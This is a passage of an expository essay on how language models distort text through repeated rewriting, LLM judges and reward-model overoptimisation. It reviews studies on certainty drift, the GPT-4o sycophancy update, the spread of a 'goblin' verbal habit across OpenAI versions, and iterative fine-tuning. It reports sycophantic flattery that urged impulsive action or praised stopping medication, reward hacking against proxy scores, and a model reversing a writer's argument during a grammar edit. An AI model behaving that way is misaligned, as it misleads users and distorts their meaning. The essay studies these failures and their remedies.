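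When asked only to paraphrase the scientific sentences, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, measured these changes. People agree only weakly about how certain a sentence sounds, but this model's judgments were closer to the average of 129 annotators than a typical annotator's were.

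Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share after five would have been 67% if each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty and nothing lowered it again, so the later paraphrases added less distortion than the first. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Telling the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

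Other properties of a text settle quickly. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model that always chose the most likely next word changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue", then back again, and kept alternating. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports weak two-step cycles of this kind in sentences and paragraphs. Similarity to the original fell mainly at the first paraphrase, then stayed roughly level for most models. Johnson similarly imagines models that become blind to their own text replacing a semicolon with a period and then restoring the semicolon.

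Facts in longer texts seem to be less stable. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models rephrase 30 news articles up to 100 times, with instructions to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly drifted from the original. Factual accuracy declined more gradually and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Accuracy fell most steeply when the text passed between three different models, so using several models doesn't by itself protect a text.

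Repeated rewriting also pulls on some properties of a text more strongly than others. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and found a stronger pull on toxicity than on length. This suggests that the growth of answers in judged loops, and in the description of summer, comes more from the request for improvement than from rewriting itself.

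These results make the essay study harder to interpret, because Pan and colleagues had no condition in which GPT-3.5 rewrote the essays five times without comments. Some of the fall in human marks may have come from rewriting alone. Rewriting alone can't explain the rise in the judge's marks, though, because the offline judge scored the same essays and its marks didn't rise in the same way.

### The same comments for people and models

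*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two effects. The study used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Since the drafts and comments were identical, differences between the revisions must come from the student or model that did the rewriting.

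To compare meanings, the researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar content lie near each other. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in the same direction, and into a region where none of the human essays lay. This also happened when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections or minimal edits. When asked for minimal edits, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. In a general revision, students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5%.

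The edits could also change a writer's argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the problems and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku was asked to correct the grammar, but it reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a clause about eventually enjoying the cars' advantages. A judge that marks essays for grammar and flow could easily miss these changes, and the next round would start from the altered claim.

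The models' use of emotional language moved away from the drafts even with the expert's comments, but it moved further without them. Comments can therefore limit some of the damage from rewriting. A specific comment can give the model a task other than replacing the writer's vocabulary.

The study doesn't show that the models' essays were worse. Nobody rated the two sets of revisions for quality, and the numbers that represent meaning also change with style. The students also knew what they had meant to say, an advantage no model could have.

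In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had the model write much of the essay were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote alone, but found it less creative and less in their own voice. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher in this group. Participants chose how much to use the model, so some of the difference may reflect who relied on it heavily. People with no firm opinion on the question might have written a neutral essay anyway.

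### A word check and several narrow critics

In the essay study, a judge with no memory of earlier drafts did not inflate its marks, but such a judge can still prefer worse writing. In 2026, a blogger who drafts posts with Claude's help had one model write five versions of a paragraph from the same notes and another choose the best. He thought the winner was worse than the paragraph he had started with. He then did a blind comparison of human paragraphs with a model's rewrites of them. He preferred the human text in 90% of pairs, and the judge preferred it in 5%.

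From the first round, a loop that follows this judge will move away from what he likes. Reversing the judge's verdicts wouldn't fix that. He points out that choosing the lowest-scoring of several drafts isn't the opposite of choosing the highest, since a draft can come last for many reasons.

He replaced the single judge with two kinds of check. A program counted words and sentence patterns typical of model-written prose. A panel of language models then looked for faults in the argument, each limited to one strictly defined kind. After six rounds, the program usually found almost nothing, and the panel still found faults but hardly any serious ones. He found the resulting prose a bit flat.

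In a blind comparison on 40 new paragraphs, the loop's designer, who was the only rater, clearly preferred the loop's output to a single rewrite by a leading model. He chose the loop's version over the human original about half the time, but he recognised some of the originals. Even with a neutral rater, an even split on 40 pairs is compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about one third to two thirds.

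The result still matters for the first view of the loop because it shows that revision can help even when a general judge is bad. A narrow critic can be wrong about whether an argument is circular, but it doesn't reward text for sounding engaging, so adding adjectives doesn't help the rewriting model. The word count doesn't measure quality either, and a model could easily cheat it by using inflated phrases that aren't on the list. He deliberately avoided optimising hard against it.

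Another option is to restrict the edits. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes a loop that revises scientific papers according to a model reviewer's comments. Before each edit is made, a second model checks that the edit is on a fixed list of permitted edits and that the passage to be replaced appears in the paper. This makes it harder to rewrite the whole paper, but a permitted edit can still make a claim more certain by changing "may" to "is".

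The blogger didn't test the word check and the critics separately, so his comparison can't show which of them closed the gap with human text. The critics need a strong model with plenty of time to reason, and he spent about $300 on the experiments in a month.

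## Whether distortions grow from one model version to the next

A model's habits can pass to the next version, because developers may continue training from the old weights or train the new version on text that the old one wrote. Small changes in each version can add up. If the odds of a habit double with each version, a habit that starts in one answer in 1,000 will appear in about half of all answers after ten versions.

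### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

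OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A shift in the weights given to reward signals can make a distortion grow, even if every signal scores answers as before. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score it 0.8 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs ratings have the rest, the flattering answer is 0.24 behind. If the primary signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer is 0.02 ahead, and reinforcement learning starts pushing the model towards flattery.

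Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' choices between answers, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

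On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt in response to the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Going back to the old weights removed the problem, so the damage from this update didn't carry over to the next version. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment".

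### Goblins

ChatGPT's strange habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins lasted through several model versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures mostly appeared in metaphors, and a single "little goblin" in an answer did no harm. GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise, which led OpenAI to look for the cause.

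"Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference without any fault in training.

OpenAI then examined the rewards by comparing outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The company doesn't give the size of the advantage, but even a small one could produce a strong habit.

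The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if the rate with the instructions rose from 1 in 100 answers to 4 in 100, the rate without them might rise from 1 in 8,000 to 4 in 8,000. The habit could spread because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

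OpenAI describes the rest as a loop:

1. A reward favours playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the text it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of this text for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given answers.
5. The next round of imitation makes the word more common still.

A search of the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

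OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less frequent in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it used these words more often than GPT-5.4, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. OpenAI added an instruction against creature words to Codex, its coding tool. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the data.

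The rise in GPT-5.5 suggests that a habit can grow after the prompt that encouraged it is gone. We can't tell which step of the loop was responsible, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, and the Nerdy reward may have affected it directly as well as through text from older models. OpenAI reports no training run in which it removed the reward but kept the data, or the reverse.

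### Words that come and go

Many verbal habits don't grow with every version. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) tested GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude models released between late 2022 and December 2025 by having them rewrite 2,000 scientific abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. "Delve" and "intricate", once typical of ChatGPT, have largely disappeared from newer models' writing. When asked to write titles, newer models such as DeepSeek's and GPT-5 nano favour "via" and "beyond" instead. All the models except GPT-5 nano strongly favoured "furthermore".

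Newer models' rewrites also tended to share more words with the originals, but they were not clearly closer in meaning. Geng and colleagues point out that the greater overlap may only mean that the models changed less of the text.

"Delve" would be much more common by now if each version simply exaggerated the last. Developers or labellers may have reacted against the word once it became notorious, but Geng and colleagues didn't test why the words changed. Published papers can't settle the question because human authors react too. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) cites a count in which "delve" increased by more than 1,500% across scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024. Its use then fell as people came to see it as a sign of machine writing, while the less notorious "significant" kept rising.

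Sycophancy can also decrease between versions. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that Anthropic ran on its own models for unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, with roughly 4,000 automated investigations of each. The difference is small, and we can't tell how it would affect everyday conversations. Wu and colleagues searched for independent measurements of the newest models up to October 1, 2026, and found few comparable ones.

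### Whether preference training chooses the words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to find out where language models' overused words come from. Their earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) had suggested that RLHF might contribute, but its preference study, with 201 participants in India, did not establish the mechanism. The new study used two versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Base was trained only to predict text, while Instruct also went through instruction tuning, safety training and DPO.

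They gave both models the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted the words in the continuations. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in Base's text and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51.4, but its reported increase of more than 8,000% is very imprecise because a rate of 0.6 is about one occurrence in all of Base's text. The list as a whole is more reliable. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the real second halves.

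This comparison can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the other training Instruct received. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether people prefer text that contains the listed words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, where one abstract used many of the words and the other used few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire labellers, and kept 4,039 ratings after removing careless participants. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

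If β is 0.1, as in the bulleted-list example, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the richer wording by about 2.6 under the best KL-penalised policy. That is far less than the 29-fold increase in "underscore", although a weaker penalty or repeated rounds could account for the difference.

The preference is also less certain than the paper claims. Its main test treats the ratings as independent, but each participant rated about 20 pairs. A second analysis, which accounts for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error that works out to 1.6 points. The result is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so it could be due to chance.

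"Nuanced" had the largest increase of all, but people chose the richer version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have started to stand out to readers, as "delve" had. That is plausible, but their experiment still doesn't explain why the use of "nuanced" increased.

Other evidence suggests that DPO doesn't produce every such habit. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often models use a contrast construction that some overuse in Mandarin. It tested 12 openly available checkpoints (saved states of a model), each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: five without fine-tuning, five with SFT, and two with both SFT and DPO. These used the construction 0 to 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text and 2.38 to 8.68 in commercial models. The commercial models may differ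 from the open ones in size, data and labellers, so this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

### Seven traits over many cycles

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that followed one trait while varying how each model learned from the last. They used models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

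The researchers studied bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, bad financial advice as a form of misalignment, and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. In each experiment, they trained a seed model on examples of one trait. In the plain fine-tuning runs, the seed model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and they trained a fresh copy of the initial model to imitate those answers. The new model wrote the answers for the next cycle.

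GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. If s(M_j) is the trait score of the model after cycle j, the researchers counted a run as growth when

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ \ge\ 15$$

This rule filters out small fluctuations, but it also misses slow growth. A trait that gained two points per cycle would take eight cycles to count as growing. However, some runs on bliss lasted 20 cycles without growth.

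Most traits stayed level or faded. Bliss stayed level when each model was trained on 250 or 1,000 answers. Traits grew only in isolated settings, usually with very little data. Faith in luck grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait had nearly vanished by the sixth cycle.

To test whether such growth was repeatable, Roe and colleagues reran several settings with new random numbers. When they kept the original seed model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of them on hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in one of 170. The second result makes growth look more fragile than it is, because at least for hopelessness, the retrained seed model often didn't have the trait to begin with. Adding two seed examples could turn a model with hardly any hopelessness into one with a lot.

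Roe and colleagues also had models write free documents instead of answers, to imitate training on internet text on a small scale. They tested three traits in 270 trials, and a trait grew in 12 of them. In one setup, misalignment and bliss grew when each model learned from 30 documents, but stayed level or faded when it learned from 50.

### Training on a preference for the latest model

When the researchers used DPO and continued from the previous cycle's weights, however, faith in luck and bliss grew in many settings, sometimes to an extreme. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never decreased, and even there growth ended after the second cycle.

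The DPO loss suggests why continuing matters. If training reached the lowest possible loss in each cycle of the continued runs, the next model would be

$$\pi_j(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the initial model and π_{j−1} the latest one. Any kind of answer that has become more common since the start becomes more common again. With β at 1, suppose that the initial model mentions luck in 10% of its answers and the seed model in 20%. The following models would mention it in 36%, then 74%, then 99%.

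With a restart, the first factor becomes π₀, and at a β of 1 the formula gives an exact copy of the latest model, so the rate stays at 20%. At a β of 0.1, the formula predicts rapid growth even with restarts. Roe and colleagues mostly did not see such growth, probably because short training on a small dataset moves a model only part of the way to the lowest loss. Restarting discards that partial change, while continuing from the latest model adds to it. This would also explain why the exception needed more data and a learning rate that stayed high.

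In these runs, an answer counted as better because it came from the latest model, and no judge was looking for luck or bliss. So a trait can grow even if no evaluator rewards it, as long as the comparisons always favor the same direction and the change stays in the weights.

| How a model learns from its predecessor | Restarting from the initial model | Continuing from the latest model |
|---|---|---|
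| Imitating its answers | Traits mostly stayed level or faded | Tested on hopelessness, with results much like those with restarts |
| Imitating its documents | 12 of 270 trials showed growth | No growth in the runs on one Qwen model |
| Preferring its answers to the initial model's | Mostly no growth | Growth in many settings |

The table fits some earlier results and not others. Roe and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who proved in a theoretical model that biases must grow under repeated training and saw a bias towards length grow in a DPO experiment. They also cite Ze Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that a political bias grew when GPT-2 trained on its own documents. GPT-2 is a much older and smaller model, and Roe and colleagues studied different traits and used different amounts of data, so imitation may preserve some traits and strengthen others.

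When a distortion grew, it usually damaged the text. In one imitation run, the model that expressed the most faith in luck wrote almost nothing but emojis. A model that expressed hopelessness kept repeating "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this damage as a natural defence, since nobody would want to use such a model. The defence is weaker with DPO, because the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high while the sentences became very short. It also failed in some of the imitation runs on sycophancy, where the model fluently praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

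### Copying, human text and rewards

When each model version is trained on the previous version's answers, rare phrases tend to disappear. If a phrase appears in 1% of a model's answers, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. A new model trained on a sample without it will probably use the phrase less, which makes the next sample even less likely to include it. Common phrases remain, so the text becomes less varied.

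According to Roe and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) and related studies found that models repeatedly trained on their own output lose quality and diversity. Roe and colleagues initially worried that a bias would keep growing once it entered such a loop. They concluded that collapse partly protects against this, because bias growth and collapse tended to occur together.

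Roe and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) and Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), who found that using real data alongside synthetic data can prevent collapse. In the example above, even if the phrase disappeared, a dataset with 10% human text would bring it back to 0.1% of the next model's training examples, and later versions would gradually recover the rest.

The same mixture does much less against a reward. Suppose that each version first imitates a mixture of human text and its predecessor's answers, and that a reward then doubles the odds of a phrase that people use 1% of the time. With no human text, the phrase eventually appears in nearly every answer. With 10% human text, it settles at 89%. With half human text, it settles at 14%. If the human share is h and the reward multiplies the odds by k, a rare phrase stays rare only if

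$$(1-h)\,k<1$$

To counter a reward that doubles the odds with human text alone, a developer would therefore need more than half of the data to come from people. If the developer knew which reward was responsible, removing it would be easier.

### How a habit could survive a restart

This arithmetic may explain how goblins could spread through OpenAI's models even if each version starts afresh. OpenAI says it usually takes a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on good responses "written by humans or existing models", and then applies reinforcement learning. Starting from the base model resembles the restart in Roe and colleagues' experiments. But if the responses from existing models contain goblins, the new model learns to mention them before reinforcement learning begins.

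If the reward doubles the odds that an answer mentions a goblin in each version, and every version starts at 1 answer in 1,000, every version ends at 2 in 1,000. If each version instead starts by copying the previous version's final rate, five versions end at about 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 in 1,000. Imitation only has to preserve the habit, as it often did in Roe and colleagues' runs, because the reward increases it in each version. Roe and colleagues didn't test this combination. Their restarted models learned from their predecessors either by imitation or by preference, but never by one after the other.

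A similar loop could strengthen flattery if users keep rewarding agreement and developers keep training on the answers that users liked. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for such a loop. The GPT-4o update can't show whether this happens, because OpenAI withdrew that version within days and describes no successor trained on its answers. Users might also stop rewarding flattery once it becomes extreme, and it would then level off.

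Both company cases involve habits that people noticed. OpenAI began counting mentions of goblins because a safety researcher had seen a few and asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. A habit that faded between versions would have been less likely to prompt an investigation, so we can't infer from these cases how often distortions grow. The versions also differed in more than their rewards and SFT data. To find out whether the reward or the data led GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, OpenAI would have to train one copy with the Nerdy reward and clean data, and another with the data full of goblins and no Nerdy reward.

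## Whether overfitting can be limited or caught in time

Several models had learned to mention goblins before OpenAI found the cause. A developer would rather prevent a policy from exploiting its evaluator, or at least notice in time to go back to an earlier version.

### Limits on movement

The KL penalty on moving away from the reference model is the same for good and bad changes. Suppose that mentioning gluten and adding "truly fascinating" each raise the reward model's score by 1 point. The best KL-penalised policy then multiplies the odds of both by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's weight, even if readers value only the mention of gluten. A larger β holds back both changes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move wherever they can be confident of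 an improvement.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a policy against a single small reward model after flipping 25% of its training labels to imitate human disagreement. Setting β to 0.2 prevented overfitting but substantially lowered the policy's gold score.

A weaker penalty can leave the policy's quality intact while the proxy score becomes misleading. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters and set β at 0.005. The gold score, an average from two larger reward models, rose and then levelled off. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. The researchers call the gap between the two scores rent, after the economists'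 term for income earned without producing anything of value.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a reward model overvalue headings, bold text and lists, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it with different values of β. Raising β from 0.0025 to 0.01 roughly halved the final increase in formatting, whereas the formula for the best KL-penalised policy predicts a cut to about a quarter. Calculations from that formula, like the earlier one for bulleted lists, may therefore overstate how far a policy moves in practice. β made little difference during the first 30 steps, so a stricter penalty would not have given a developer more time to notice the extra formatting.

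Early stopping limits how far the policy moves by ending the training, but the developer has to know when to stop. This is true even if each round restarts from the base policy, because the policy can overfit within a round. Neither the proxy score nor the KL divergence shows when to stop, since both can rise before and after the gold score peaks.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training when an automatic detector finds signs of reward hacking. In a GPT-4 evaluation, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained this way gave better answers than one trained with a KL penalty. *EvalStop* (2026) instead monitors the policy's scores on separate tests. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overfitting, and it flagged only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Two simpler rules, which stopped at a fixed point or when the training loss levelled off, either stopped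 far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many overfitting ones. *EvalStop* still needs to be tested on real training runs.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, they will disagree about a text that one of them overrates. Suppose five reward models score the two bread paragraphs as follows.

| Paragraph | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
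|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gushing | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.8 | 1.07 |
| Plain | 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |

One high score gives the gushing paragraph the higher average, but the plain paragraph comes out ahead if we use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement among the scores.

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules with five reward models trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. When the models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers and the labels were noisy, the final gold score was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Averaging still overfitted, but the other two rules did not. With reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overfitting, and a penalty of β = 0.01, a twentieth of what the single reward model needed, eliminated the rest without a noticeable loss of performance.

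These rules work only if the models' scores are comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss allows one model to score every text about 100 points lower than the others, in which case the lowest score always comes from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

In one study, researchers varied how different the reward models were by pretraining five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and turning each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on familiar text, but two models with different pretraining picked different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with an ensemble of differently pretrained models beat the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining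 and 85.3% for a single model.

Even the more varied ensemble failed when all its members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and lost their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong. If all five reward models score lists 0.3 too high, their average and lowest scores are also 0.3 too high, and there is no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on text far from their training data.

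Combining reward models from different families may not help. When Wang, Du and colleagues rewarded a policy with the lower of two scores, from a Qwen-based and a Llama-based reward model, its answers beat the starting policy's in 61.4% of comparisons, against 66.6% with the Qwen-based model alone. Penalising length instead lowered the figure to 60.4%. Two other language models judged the comparisons, and each remedy was tested in only two runs.

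Scoring every text with five models also takes a lot of compute. Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several reward models to make one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes this kind of averaging as a way to make scores on unfamiliar text more reliable, but Eisenstein and colleagues note that averaging had been applied only to models with shared pretraining. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, averaging the weights of the smallest reward models made little difference.

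Other researchers have built reward models from specialised sub-networks, which generally makes scoring slower, according to UMM-RM. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model information from inside the policy, which raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2% to 8.0%. The gain was 2.9% to 6.1% after adjustment for length, so longer answers probably account for part of the unadjusted gain.

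### Learning from writers and readers

A developer can train a reward model on better examples of good prose instead of replacing a general judge with narrow critics. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 model-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited to remove faults such as clichés and redundancy. Each edited paragraph counts as better than its original, and both have scores from 1 to 10. The two versions share most of their content, so the preference depends more on the writing than a choice between two unrelated answers would.

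The best resulting reward model matched human choices 74.3% of the time on a benchmark of five datasets, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3.

| Pairs in the dataset | Trained reward model | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and a model's version of it | 99.8% | 67.7% |
| Model-written paragraphs and experts' edits | 72.6% | 41.4% |
| Longer stories by people and models | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Passages by established authors and by students imitating them | 67.3% | 67.5% |
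| Chatbot Arena answers | 51.0% | 59.6% |

The trained model's lead comes entirely from the first two datasets in the table. On the other three, o3 averaged 70.8% and the trained model 66.3%. A commercial detector of machine-written text scored 100% on the first dataset, so a reward model can do well there just by recognising human text. The second dataset is the same kind of data the model was trained on. The first two results still matter for a revision loop, because a judge that picks a model's prose over a person's will favour the wrong revisions. GPT-4o chose the human text in only 7.5% of the pairs in the first dataset.

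Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the reward model to choose among 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen version, a random edit and the first draft, giving them average ranks of 1.58, 2.09 and 2.26. When two versions' scores differed by at most half a point, writers preferred the higher-scoring one only about 55% of the time. This rose to about 80% when the gap exceeded 3 points, so a loop using this reward model should ignore small gains. Nobody trained a policy against the reward model, so we don't know how well its scores would match writers' preferences under stronger optimisation.

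*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of human-written short stories from a Reddit forum and counts the one with more upvotes as better. It balances the pairs so that a judge can't do well just by choosing the longer story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge, agreed with the votes on 73% of 2,480 test pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

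The trained reward models were less accurate on stories written by a model than on human stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each for 40 prompts, and one of the reward models picked the best and worst. Crowdworkers preferred the story it picked as best only 56.4% of the time. Individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, which may explain part of the drop, but a reward model used in a loop would have to score model-written text like this.

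Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, and newer models may judge stories better. In Wang, Du and colleagues' study, the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with the gold reward models on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. But this measures agreement with other models on general chatbot answers, not with readers of fiction.

### A judge needs its own test set

Developers can also overfit a judge to the human ratings they use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop in which a language-model judge rated software code from 1 to 5 and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ones. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, 80% of the judge's ratings matched the human ones exactly, but on the full set of 54, only 51.9% did.

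Luck alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of the instructions on 15 cases, each with a true accuracy of 52%. The standard error of each version's score is about 13 points, so if the versions' errors are independent, the best of them will score about 76%.

Overfitting may not explain all of the drop in Wahi's experiment, though. People had rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match those people rated the other 39, so the larger test also used a different source of labels. Even without any selection, 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%.

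On the full set, four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria did not improve agreement from the initial 46.3%. Making the judge give its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 51.9%, or three more directories than at the start. But Fein and colleagues found that, for stories, reward models trained to reason before choosing were less accurate. Advice about how to prompt a judge may therefore not transfer from one kind of text to another, so developers need to test it on their own texts.

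Wahi also held out test cases in a loop that improved instructions for editing contracts. After one round, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the study's only defensible evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases, but a rise of 10.5 points on 19 cases means only two more passed.

### A stopping rule

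In an invented example, a developer trains six successive versions of the bread policy. After each round, readers who didn't label any of the training data compare 400 paragraphs from the new version with paragraphs from the original policy.

| Round | Proxy score | Readers who prefer the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 58% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 4 | 2.3 | 65% |
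| 5 | 2.6 | 61% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 57% |

Wahi's loop gives a warning when the training score rises but the held-out score does not. Here that first happens in round 4, when the held-out score falls from 66% to 65%. But each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the fall could be chance. Even if a policy really improved by one point per round, its measured score would fall in about 38% of rounds.

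The developer could instead stop only when two rounds in a row fail to beat the best held-out score, then keep the version with that score. That would mean stopping after round 5 and keeping version 3. If the policy were really improving by one point per round, any given score would have about an 18% chance of beating both of the next two, so this rule gives fewer false alarms but takes an extra round of training. Using the proxy score alone, the developer would choose version 6, which readers like about as much as version 1.

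The same rule can work when revising a single text. The held-out score could come from a judge that hasn't seen the conversation, like the offline judge in Pan and colleagues' essay study. The writer should save every version and would need several ratings of each, because a single rating is very noisy.

### When the check becomes a target

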